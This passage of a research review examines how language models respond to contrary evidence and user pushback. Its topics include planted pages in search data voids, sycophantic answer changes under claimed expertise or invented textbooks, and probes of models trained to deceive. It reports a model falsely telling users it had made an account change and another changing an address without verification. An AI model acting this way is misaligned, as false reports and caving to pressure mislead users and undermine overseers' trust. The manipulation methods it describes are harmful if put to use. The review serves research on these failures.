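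Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the better source but did not use this in its answers. GPT-5.4 responded weakly to a source's track record but strongly to whether reports came from separate observations, which is what should matter when several pages agree. GPT-6 Sol responded strongly to the track record and weakly to whether the observations were separate. These results show no sign of a general skill at weighing evidence that improves from one model to the next, even between two models from the same company. The scenarios state each source's track record and the origin of each report, which web pages seldom do, so the models probably perform worse on real pages.

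### When one page has the subject to itself

A search can also return only one page that discusses the claim. Researchers call a topic with little or no reliable content a data void, and someone can create one by inventing a name. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who hears of a made-up supplement called Ulvexa on a forum and asks a chatbot whether it is safe for children. The chatbot searches and finds only pages the seller wrote.

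The researchers built 56 such voids on the live web, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The planted page turned up in 31% of the answers, and in 42.3% when it was on an established site or one the researchers had submitted to search engines. When it did turn up, the chatbot nearly always repeated its content and cited it. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used the content carried a warning. Asking a sceptical question helped slightly, though the study was only large enough to rule out big effects.

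The planted pages are not strictly contrary evidence. They describe something that didn't exist when the models were trained, so the models had no prior answer to contradict and no knowledge to check the pages against. The models could still have told users that they had found only one source, but they usually didn't.

In 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, possibly for a similar reason. Hardly anyone writes seriously about how many rocks to eat, so a joke can match the question better than any sensible page. Unlike with Ulvexa, the model surely had contrary knowledge about rocks. Most likely, the system was built to summarise search results and did so without judging whether they were true, much as GPT-4o may have followed its prompt's instruction to use the document.

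A shortage of sources also affects answers on political topics. According to Guerra and colleagues, Alyukov and others recently found Kremlin-linked websites in the answers of several popular chatbots, and attributed this to a lack of other sources rather than a flood of propaganda.

Other pages in the search results do not necessarily protect a model from a false claim. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulated a web search that returned ten documents and varied how many supported a fabricated claim. Models accepted the claim 88.1% of the time when one document supported it and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more did. Other pages help only if they address the claim, which pages written before it was invented cannot do.

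### Replies that changed someone's mind

Unlike web pages, real arguments between people can come with a record of whether they changed someone's mind. Users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView post an opinion for others to dispute and mark a reply with a Δ if it changes their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from these threads. Both replies in a pair answer the same post, but only one earned a Δ. Eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5, played the poster, read one reply at a time and judged whether it had changed the poster's view.

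The models disagreed with the real authors in 41% to 46% of cases, which is not much better than tossing a coin. The models agreed with one another considerably more often. To find out what each group responded to, Chen and colleagues fitted a statistical model with nine features of the post and the reply, once for people and once for the eight models together. An odds ratio above 1 means a feature is associated with more changes of mind, and a ratio below 1 with fewer.

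| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply shares fewer words with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Longer replies were more persuasive to both groups. This can be reasonable, since a longer reply has room for more reasons, but the thread data don't distinguish reasons from padding. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) had models write persuasive texts of different lengths for other models and also found that longer texts usually worked better, though not every increase in length helped.

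People and the models differed most clearly in how they responded to new content. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in words, and presumably ideas, that were absent from their post, whereas the models preferred replies that overlapped more with the post. New information is a good reason to change one's mind, since the author has already considered what the post says. The models' preference for overlap resembles the way relevance swayed the older models that Wan and colleagues tested.

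Purely emotional appeals also succeeded less often with models (24%) than with people (42%), but only about 1% of the replies were purely emotional. Appeals to expertise or personal experience generally worked better on models than on people when a reply combined them with other appeals.

To make these judgements, the models read an opinion in the prompt and said whether a person who held it would give it up. The models did not hold the opinions themselves. The results therefore show which features a model associates with persuasion, but its own answers might change for other reasons.

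To test the effect of role, Chen and colleagues asked the same eight models to predict, as outside observers, whether the author would change their mind. All eight accepted fewer arguments as observers than as the author. As the author, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly reported a change of mind in 37.6% of all cases and missed a real one in 8.0%. As an observer, it wrongly predicted a change in 8.6% and missed a real one in 38.2%. The replies were identical in both roles, so much of the model's apparent gullibility came from being the person addressed.

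The forum's record of changed minds doesn't measure truth either. A Δ shows that a reply changed someone's mind, perhaps with a bad argument, and a missing Δ may only mean that the post's author stopped reading. A model that disagrees with the forum's users is a poor stand-in for them, which was the researchers' main concern, but it may judge arguments as well as they do.

### Arguments on contested issues

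MillStone, a benchmark by Triedman and Shmatikov, measures whether arguments change the position a model states. It uses 107 disputed issues from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website and about a thousand arguments that people wrote for one side or the other. The researchers reworded the questions neutrally and asked each model to choose a side, first without arguments and then with arguments that were all on one side, split three to one, or balanced. Each question came in six wordings, and the models answered each wording 15 times.

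Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against. With three arguments for removal and one against, it favoured removal 93.3% of the time. With one for and three against, it opposed removal 59.4% of the time.

Triedman and Shmatikov summarise such shifts in an open-mindedness score from 0 to 100. The score counts only flips in the model's most common answer, weighted by the size of the change. Balanced arguments get a weight of three, three-to-one mixtures a weight of two, and one-sided arguments a weight of one. The five models tested on every issue scored between 5.2 and 7.1. Grok 3 had the highest score, 10.6, on a subset of ten issues on which models disagree strongly.

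These scores look tiny, but 100 is not a sensible target, because a model could reach it only by reversing its position even when every argument supported that position. A model that always sided with the majority of the arguments, and kept its first answer when they were balanced, would score 33 on issues where it started out unanimous. The weights also give a model the most credit for reversing when the arguments are balanced, which is when a sound reader has the least reason to change position.

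The averages also combine issues with large swings and issues with none. Llama 3.1 405B condemned the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, every time when it read only arguments against it. Adding one argument in favour cut this to 6.7%, perhaps because it restored a view Llama already held. A single argument moved eight of the nine models by more than 50 points on at least one issue, but all five models tested on the full set had issues on which even one-sided arguments changed nothing.

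Arguments can also change whether a model answers at all. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time when the prompt contained no arguments, but it stopped declining when arguments were added, even balanced ones. Balanced arguments don't favour either side, so their weight doesn't explain the change. Perhaps adding them made the task look like assessing a text instead of stating an opinion.

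Most of these issues have no agreed answer, so MillStone can't be used to judge whether a model was right to change its position, and selectivity doesn't apply. All the arguments were also of publishable quality. Adding weak or irrelevant arguments of the same length would show whether the models were swayed by the reasoning or by which side had more text.

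## Experiments in which a speaker disputes the model's answer

A user who types "that's wrong" addresses the model directly, unlike a web page that contradicts it. In Chen and colleagues' forum experiment, eight models accepted more arguments when they played the person being addressed than when they played an observer. A dispute can therefore change a model's answer through what the speaker says or simply because someone has objected. Experimenters can separate these effects by varying either the argument or the speaker while keeping the other the same.

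### Reasons from the same user

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, did both with eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model answered multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers picked questions on which another model had disagreed, and used that model's reasoning as the challenge. The challenger was right in roughly half of the pairs, and the wrong challenges were ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to deceive.

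The user's message took six forms. Three asked the model to assess a piece of reasoning, which appeared in full, with half of its sentences missing, or as only a final answer. The other three were casual remarks, such as "The answer should be C". In a seventh test, the model acted as a judge. It saw the question and both answers in one message, with no objection from a user, and picked the more accurate answer.

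| Form of the challenge | Wrong challenge accepted | Right challenge accepted | Selectivity (points) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only, to be assessed | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15 | 0.50 |
| Half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 18 | 0.45 |
| All of the reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21 | 0.54 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22 | 0.56 |
| One sentence on where the arguments part | 38.1% | 58.8% | 21 | 0.53 |
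| "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17 | 0.77 |
| No user, both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 25 | 0.64 |

These are averages over the eight models. Kim and Khashabi did not calculate d′. The d′ values in the last column are calculated from the averages, which hides differences between models, so they are only a rough guide.

The models accepted 16.4% of wrong challenges that gave only an answer and 45.2% of those that gave a full argument. The speaker and the request were nearly the same in both cases, so the increase must come from the text, though its length may matter as much as its logic. Arguments raised acceptance of right challenges slightly more than acceptance of wrong ones, so selectivity (the gap between the two acceptance rates) rose from 15 to 21 points, but d′ hardly changed. The arguments mostly made the models more willing to change their answers, and barely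 improved their judgement of when to do so.

That is a poor result, because a model can check an argument about a logic puzzle line by line but cannot check a claim about a drug dose that way. The result is partly due to the choice of questions, which were harder than average because a pair exists only where two models disagreed.

The quality of the reasoning did have some effect. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade both arguments in 319 pairs on a 25-point scale. When a model gave way, the challenger's argument had scored 0.9 points higher than its own on average, and when it kept its answer, 2.6 points lower. The gap between the two groups is about half a standard deviation. The grader is also a language model and may score highly the same polish that swayed the others, so this is weaker evidence of sound judgement than it appears.

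The most effective challenge, "The answer should be C", gave no argument and succeeded 75.7% of the time against models that had been right. Asking the model to assess a bare answer, also without reasons, succeeded 16.4% of the time. The wording alone therefore made a difference of 59 points, about twice the effect of a full argument. Some models may have read the remark as an instruction to output C.

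Kim and Khashabi conclude from the low selectivity of casual assertiveness that it changes right and wrong answers indiscriminately. But the remark has the highest value of the seven in the d′ column, which suggests otherwise. Selectivity can fall just because a model has become more compliant, and the remark clearly made the models much readier to agree.

### The same argument without a speaker

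The side-by-side test presents the same reasoning as the full argument, but without an objecting user. Acceptance of wrong arguments fell from 45.2% to 31.1%, so nearly a third of these acceptances came from presenting the argument as a user's objection. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 80.3% of them from a user and 43.4% as a judge, and GPT-4.1 accepted 23.5% and 13.4%. Only GPT-4o mini accepted more as a judge (35.7% against 26.8%).

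The test does not completely isolate the speaker's effect, because the instructions also differ. The user asks the model to weigh the new reasoning with its earlier analysis, while the judge must say which of two answers is more accurate. Even as judges, with no user to please, the models chose a wrong argument over their own correct one in 31% of cases.

### Objections that name an answer

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) compared four increasingly elaborate rebuttals on mathematics and medical questions. The first is a bare objection, and the others successively add a claim of expertise, an invented justification and an invented citation. The rebuttals with a citation led models to wrong answers most often, which fits the idea that scholarly detail persuades whether or not it is real.

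Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a flaw in this design. When the objection follows the model's answer, the first two rebuttals only tell the model that it is wrong, while the last two also name a different answer. The third rebuttal therefore adds both an answer and a reason to the second, so the design cannot isolate the effect of the reason.

Gupta and colleagues tested the missing version, in which the user objects after the model answers and names a different answer, on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. For Llama-3.1-8B in SycEval's set-up, the gain was 49.5 points for the bare objection and 47.5 points for the objection with a claim of expertise. It was only a few points for the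 two stronger rebuttals, which already named an answer. Some of the gain is unsurprising, since a model is unlikely to adopt an answer that nobody has mentioned.

The same flaw affects another of SycEval's results. Fanous and colleagues reported that models gave way in 61.75% of cases when the objection came before the model had answered and in 56.52% when it came afterwards. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones. Objections made in advance always name an answer. When Gupta and colleagues named one in both versions, models gave way more often to the later objection in three of the five combinations of model and task. This reversal may not carry over to the commercial models SycEval tested, because Gupta and colleagues used small open ones, but SycEval's comparison doesn't establish the effect of timing either.

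Where the prompt puts the instruction about how to format the reply can also affect how often a model gives up a right answer. Moving that instruction from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give up right answers 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. The Qwen2.5-3B figure depends somewhat on which questions are scored, but the difference between the two models was statistically significant.

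### What a bare contradiction should be worth

A user's answer is some evidence even without reasons, and its weight depends on how often such users are right. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) told the model how accurate its adviser was, so it did not have to guess. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The next prompt gave another language model's choice and that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. This adviser was fictitious and never gave a reason.

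Because the adviser's accuracy is known, Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which Gemma's confidence should change. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its choice and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. The odds in favour of Gemma's choice are multiplied by 3/7, falling from 4:1 to about 1.7:1. Its confidence should drop by 17 points, to 63%, and it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise by 10 points, to 90%.

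Kumaran and colleagues calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, after adjusting them to match how often it was right. When the prompt hid Gemma's first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice moved it only 1.095 times as far as it should have. In the example, opposing advice that should lower Gemma's confidence by 17 points would lower it by about 43, to 37%. Gemma would then switch to an answer that a reader who weighed the advice correctly would still think less likely.

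Gemma's result looks more like a specific reaction to being contradicted than a general habit of discounting its first opinion, which Kawada and Kellis measured in other models. That habit would not explain both ratios. If Gemma gave its original odds half their proper weight, opposing advice would move it about twice as far as it should, but supporting advice would move it much less than it should. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but add that simple deference should also have exaggerated the effect of agreement.

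The points at which Gemma switched answers show the same thing more directly. A rational model would follow an opposing adviser only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which a sound reader switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
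| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice provides no information about the right answer. Gemma still followed such an adviser more often than not, unless Gemma was at least 77% sure of its own answer. A bare assertion can therefore sway the model without any supporting reason or detail, and a false assertion does so as easily as a true one. Experiments that compare a bare assertion with a coherent passage measure only the additional effect of the passage.

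Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice in 85.0% of cases when the prompt hid its first answer and in 39.2% when the prompt showed it. Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident in it even without any advice. After correcting for this boost, Kumaran and colleagues still found that Gemma gave opposing advice twice as much weight as it should have. The two errors work against each other, and with its answer in view Gemma ended up slightly more confident in it, on average, than it should have been. The 2.58 therefore does not mean that Gemma gives way too often in ordinary conversation, where a model can see what it said before.

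The boost was not significant when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. GPT-4o also over-reacted to opposing advice. Both GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, stuck to answers they could see. The researchers could not measure o1-preview's over-reaction because they had no access to its probabilities.

### Claimed expertise and invented textbooks

The accuracy of real users is seldom known. Instead, they say they are experts or cite a book. Basta and colleagues tested how such claims affect seven models from four companies: GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, and three sizes of Ministral 3. They gathered up to 150 questions that a model consistently answered correctly and up to 150 that it consistently got wrong, on law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics. A simulated user then disputed the answer, wrongly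 in the first group and rightly in the second.

The user's messages followed a fixed pattern in which one clause changed, such as "I work in this field" in "That's not right. I work in this field. Please change your answer to B." In some conversations the user just disagreed or repeated the same answer up to five times. In others the clause cited a textbook. The book was a standard work when the user was right, such as *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen and colleagues, and an invented one when the user was wrong, such as Vandermeer's *Principles of Computing Systems*. None of the messages gave a reason, and those with citations claimed that the book settled the matter without reporting anything it contained.

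In each cell below, the first figure is how often the model accepted the user's answer when the user was wrong, and the second is how often it did so when the user was right.

| Model | Asked only to double-check | Plain disagreement | Claimed expertise | Cited textbook | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 1% / 5% | 3% / 40% | 5% / 56% | 14% / 70% | 21% / 83% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% / 3% | 4% / 46% | 7% / 61% | 14% / 67% | 25% / 83% |
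| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% / 12% | 55% / 79% | 82% / 92% | 97% / 93% | 93% / 96% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 11% / 39% | 53% / 83% | 75% / 90% | 78% / 86% | 69% / 92% |

Llama is missing because it accepted at least 96% of answers from both right and wrong users, whatever they offered in support. But it seldom changed a right answer when asked only to double-check.

The textbooks made five of the seven models readier to give way. This was nearly the whole effect for the two GPT-6 models, whose d′ stayed between 1.5 and 1.8 across all four kinds of pressure. They told right users from wrong ones about equally well but needed less to convince them. For DeepSeek and the three Ministral models, d′ fell as well. DeepSeek accepted 97% of the answers backed by an invented book and 93% of those backed by a real one, a difference small enough to be chance, so whether the book existed apparently made no difference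 to this model.

No message contained an argument, so the GPT-6 models must have distinguished right users from wrong ones in some other way. They could rework the question using the proposed answer, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Their wrong answers may also have been easier to change, even though the models had given them consistently. A request to double-check, which proposed no answer, changed wrong answers more often than right ones in every model. Recognising the real books could also have helped, but there is no sign that it did, since GPT-6's d′ was no higher with citations than with plain disagreement.

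Basta and colleagues assume that a vigilant model would give no weight to a credential it cannot verify, which seems too strict. People who say they work in a field are presumably right about it more often than people who don't, even if some of them are lying, so the claim deserves a likelihood ratio slightly above 1. This would justify GPT-6 Luna Pro's rise from accepting 3% of wrong answers to accepting 5%, but DeepSeek's rise from 55% to 82% is far too large.

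Stronger wording did little to make models give way. Six claims of expertise ranged from working in the field to being "one of the recognised authorities on this subject", and four human raters agreed closely on how to rank them by strength. In single-message tests across the different kinds of pressure, only Ministral 14B was clearly more likely to give way when the wording was stronger. Both GPT-6 models were less likely to. This may be reasonable, because few real experts introduce themselves as recognised authorities.

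After each conversation, the researchers asked the model whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models that had changed their answers acknowledged the message's influence. Ministral 8B denied it in 30.5% of the cases in which it had abandoned a correct answer, though human coders often disagreed about how to classify these explanations.

### Instructions to resist, and requests to act

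Basta and colleagues also repeated the conversations on three models with two system prompts, which are instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. One warned the model not to simply agree with the user. The other told it to treat insistence and claimed expertise as reasons to re-check its answer, and to change the answer only for an argument or fact that held up when checked.

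The longer instruction mostly made models less likely to accept a speaker's answer, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-6 Luna abandoned right answers 0.7% of the time when self-declared experts disputed them, down from 6.7%, but it accepted only 31.9% of the experts' corrections, down from 60.8%. Llama accepted 10.7% of wrong experts' answers, down from 97.3%, and 38.0% of right experts' answers, down from 98.6%. Ministral 3B hardly changed. Only Llama's d′ improved reliably, and part of that gain came from moving its rates away from 100%, where d′ is hard to measure.

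Llama still accepted 70.0% of wrong answers under the longer instruction when the user cited an invented textbook. The instruction told the model to resist claims of expertise and to consider specific evidence. Llama apparently treated a title and an edition number as evidence, though the user had not said what the book contained.

In a second study, the same seven models worked as customer-support agents. Their instructions allowed them to change an account's email address only when a system message confirmed that the user had passed verification. Unverified users pressed them by claiming expertise, appealing to what others thought, citing books and repeating themselves. Both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek, Llama and Ministral 14B each had 960 such conversations and never made the change, and they granted at least 98% of verified requests. These five included the two models that had abandoned right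 answers most readily in the first study.

The smaller Ministral models did worse. Ministral 3B changed the address without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke the rule, but it refused half of the verified requests, and in a fifth of them it falsely told the user it had made the change.

The contrast between the two studies suggests that models made some of their concessions in the first because they were asked to. Nearly every message in that study ended by asking the model to change its answer, and by default nothing told it to refuse. In the second study, a developer's rule forbade the change, and a system message that the model was told to trust settled whether the rule applied. A model that gives a different answer when asked to may not believe it, just as a model told to answer from a document may repeat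 a wrong dose without believing it. The second study used a single type of scenario with an unusually clear rule, so it provides little evidence about requests where the agent has to judge the evidence for itself.

### True statements that mislead

Selected true statements can lead a model to a conclusion they do not support, even if nobody contradicts the model. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this on 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The models read feeds of truthful posts about six news events, selected to favour one rumour without stating it as fact. Each model wrote its own account of the event before saying whether the feed supported the rumour.

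Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of the 14 models accepted them more than 65% of the time. In one feed about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café, the posts mentioned 13 people and, separately, hostages, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages. In another, a police officer was present when the attack on the newspaper Charlie Hebdo began, and later posts reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, though the feed didn't give the order of the deaths. In 56 of 84 combinations of model and event, the model rated its confidence in its own account at 0.8 or higher and then accepted the rumour in at least half of the runs.

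No speaker disputed the models' answers here, so deference to an objector cannot explain the result. The models supplied the missing link themselves because it made the posts fit together, which is the error that the conjunction fallacy would predict. The measure is somewhat harsh because it counts a failure whenever a model accepts a claim that no single post established, even when several posts together make it reasonable.

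Hu and colleagues found that removing the most influential post from a feed weakened belief in the rumour more than removing one at random. They then built artificial worlds in which they knew every fact, and the models responded similarly when the posts did support the conclusion. How much a post changes a model's belief therefore doesn't show whether the post is good evidence.

Acceptance stayed above 50% even when the researchers took the majority verdict of five separate runs, or had a judge model review the feed together with the five reports. The theory of witnesses would predict this, because five copies of one model that read the same posts are not independent, and their agreement adds little to what one of them concluded.

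These agents only reported to a judge and did not argue with one another. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again, which Hu and colleagues note can improve accuracy. The full-argument test by Kim and Khashabi resembles one turn of such a debate, since the challenge is another model's reasoning, although only the challenger argues. Models that were right gave up their answer in 45.2% of these exchanges, and models that were wrong accepted the correct answer in 66.4%. At these rates, if the challenger is right in half of disagreements, the exchange raises the share of right answers from 50% to about 61%. The gain disappears if the challenger is right in fewer than about 40% of disagreements. An adviser that sets out to mislead is right far less often than that, and in the experiment by Robinson and colleagues malicious advice more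 than halved the share of tasks that models solved.

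## What models register internally and what they absorb in training

Kawada and Kellis found that some models adopted broken solutions when solving a problem but rejected the same solutions when checking them. So a model may repeat a false text even though something in its processing marks the text as false. Some researchers look for such a mark in the numbers a model computes while it reads. Others train models on false text and test what the models absorb. Internal measurements can show that a model contains some information without showing that the information affects its answers.

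### Attention heads that change sides

Each layer of a language model updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and units called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some researchers divided the most influential heads into memory heads, which push the output toward what the model learned in training, and context heads, which push it toward the prompt. If that division held, engineers could make a model rely on its memory by switching off the context heads.

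Li and colleagues tested the division on Gemma-2b with questions about capital cities. They switched off one head at a time and recorded how the probability of each answer changed. After a false sentence, switching off any one of four influential heads raised the probability of the false capital by 0.11 to 0.18, which means these heads had been suppressing it. After a coherent false paragraph, switching off two of the same heads lowered the probability of the false capital by 0.17 and 0.13 and made the true capital more likely, so those two heads had been promoting the false answer.

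Larger parts of the model behaved similarly. Switching off almost any layer made the true capital less likely when the prompt contained no false text, but more likely after a false paragraph. This is partly unsurprising, because the true capital had a probability of only about 0.03 after the false paragraph, so damaging the model could hardly lower it further. Switching off more of the helpful heads together worked only up to a point. Switching off the most helpful head raised the true capital's probability to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

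Li and colleagues changed the answers by intervening on the heads, so their experiment shows that the heads influence the answer. It doesn't show that any head assesses whether the paragraph is true. A head that copies city names from the prompt would favour the false capital however believable the paragraph was.

### Valid arguments and true conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid in traditional logic, although its conclusion is false. The parts of a coherent false passage likewise support a claim that isn't true. A reader who confused validity with truth would give a false claim too much credit for being well supported.

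Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on this distinction. Their 1,280 arguments each had two premises and a conclusion. In the paper, "plausible" means true in the real world, which is narrower than the usual sense. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly when it answered at once.

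| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Models did about 35 percentage points better, on average, when the truth of the conclusion pointed to the right verdict. When they worked step by step before answering, the gap shrank to about 10 points, and for Qwen3-14B it shrank from 21 points to 1.

To compare how a model represents truth and validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged its activations over the statements it labeled true and over those it labeled false, then took the difference. This gave them a direction for truth in the space of activations. They found a direction for validity in the same way and measured how similar the two directions were, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged between 0.53 and 0.64 for the two main models. The validity direction had a similarity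 of only 0.10 to 0.13 with a direction for whether one word names a broader category than another, and it was slightly opposed to a direction for harmlessness.

Adding the truth direction to a model's activations changed its verdicts on validity, and adding the validity direction changed its verdicts on truth. Models whose truth and validity directions overlapped more also showed a larger bias. This suggests one way a well-argued falsehood could gain credibility, although Bertolazzi and colleagues tested short arguments and single statements, not passages that contradict what a model knows.

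The overlap doesn't determine how a model will answer, though. It stayed high when the models worked step by step, while the bias nearly disappeared. The directions were also measured just before the model stated its verdict, so they might represent approval in general. The harmlessness result counts against this, since "harmless" is an approving verdict too.

### Where a signal for truth could come from

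Researchers often look for representations of truth inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as true or false, from the model's activations. Probes trained on some subjects often work on others, which is surprising at first because nobody labels the model's training text as true or false.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that models develop an internal truth signal because falsehoods cluster. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false. If falsehoods were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high. A model that tracks whether a text has been truthful so far can therefore predict the rest of it a little better.

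They then trained very small models on sequences of two invented facts that were either both right or both random. The models first memorised the facts and later developed a signal that separated true sequences from false ones. They became more confident in their own knowledge of the second fact after a true first fact, and less confident after a false one. Here, "true" means only that an answer is the most frequent one for its subject in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues also found that false statements at the start of a prompt bias the later predictions of ordinary pretrained models.

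On this account, the signal for one claim depends partly on the claims around it. In the passage about Lyon, the correct statement that the Rhône meets the Saône there would presumably make a model more likely to treat the invented move of the capital as true. This is a guess, because Ravfogel and colleagues did not test longer passages that mix true background with a false claim.

### What probes find when the context is false

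A probe can learn any feature that separates its training examples, which may not be truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival in every test, and trained a probe to recover the secret value from the model's conversations with the ally.

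On conversations with the rival, the probe scored 0.006 on a scale where 1 means it ranks every case correctly, 0.5 means guessing and 0 means it ranks every case backwards. The probe may have learned to detect what the model should say instead of what is true, because it was trained on conversations with the ally, where the two are always the same. A probe trained on conversations with both the ally and the rival scored 1.000 on the same activations, which suggests that the model had not hidden the truth or replaced it with the lie.

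A related fault appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, which Jayabahu only instructed to deceive. Two probes that were both perfect on the ally's conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with the rival. So when a probe seems to show that a model has lost track of the truth, the result may only reflect how the researcher trained the probe. Jayabahu also stresses that recovering the value doesn't prove that the model uses it. Because the prompt states the value, the probe may also be detecting a copy of the prompt. The game is therefore an imperfect guide to cases where a false passage contradicts a fact learned in training, since the prompt then doesn't contain the true answer.

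Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, encountered the same ambiguity with Gemma 3 27B. Their probe separated right from wrong answers to basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Then they told the model it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of each real answer. After a few exchanges, the probe rated the wrong answers as factual. They trained a new probe on questions asked with and without this instruction, so that it could not succeed just by detecting the expected answer.

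The new probe still changed its ratings during longer conversations. In one, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Another was about whether the model was conscious. By the end, the probe rated false answers about the conversation's topic as factual, while its ratings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. Lampinen and colleagues had put these conversations in Gemma's prompt as though Gemma had written them.

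These results suggest that a false context changes what a model represents as true only about the subject of that context. A reader who really accepted that a chatbot was a god would have to revise many other beliefs. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model instead takes up a role the conversation calls for. A science-fiction story in the prompt had a much weaker effect when its wording made clear that it was a story, so the presentation of a text seems to matter as well as its content. The consciousness questions are a poor test of truth because some have no agreed answer, which is partly why the researchers included the chakra conversation.

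Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, used some of the contrary passages from the dataset of Xie and colleagues. For each statement, they took the difference between a model's activations just before a true response and just before a false one. They then measured the angle between the differences with and without a passage in the prompt. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, passages that contradicted the model's knowledge produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In three of the four, the angle grew again in the later layers.

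Adarsh and colleagues interpret the late growth as a sign that memory and context are still competing. That is possible, but the contrary passages were also longer, averaging 82 words against 51, and somewhat harder to read, which could also explain the growth. A larger angle shows that the passage changed the model's processing more, which could happen whether the model accepted the passage or resisted it.

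When a prompt contains a passage, a "true" statement can be one that matches the world or one that matches the passage. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes the two because an answer can be faithful to a false passage. According to Adarsh and colleagues' summary of that work, probes trained on ordinary facts generalize to questions answered from a passage. If so, a probe that rates a statement as true in that setting may only be detecting agreement with the passage.

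### Models trained on contradictory answers

Experimenters can control all of a small model's training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so neither answer was in the majority. The errors were random in one set of training data, while in the other the wrong solutions to each type of problem all used the same false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*.

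The usual test compares the probability a model gives to the correct answer with the probability it gives to one wrong answer. This flatters the model when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model just reproduces what it read, with a probability of 50% on the correct answer and 5% on each of ten possible errors. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any single error, although the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore added up all the errors that could have occurred:

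share of the correct answer = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P over all possible errors)

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%.

| Parameters | Random errors | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
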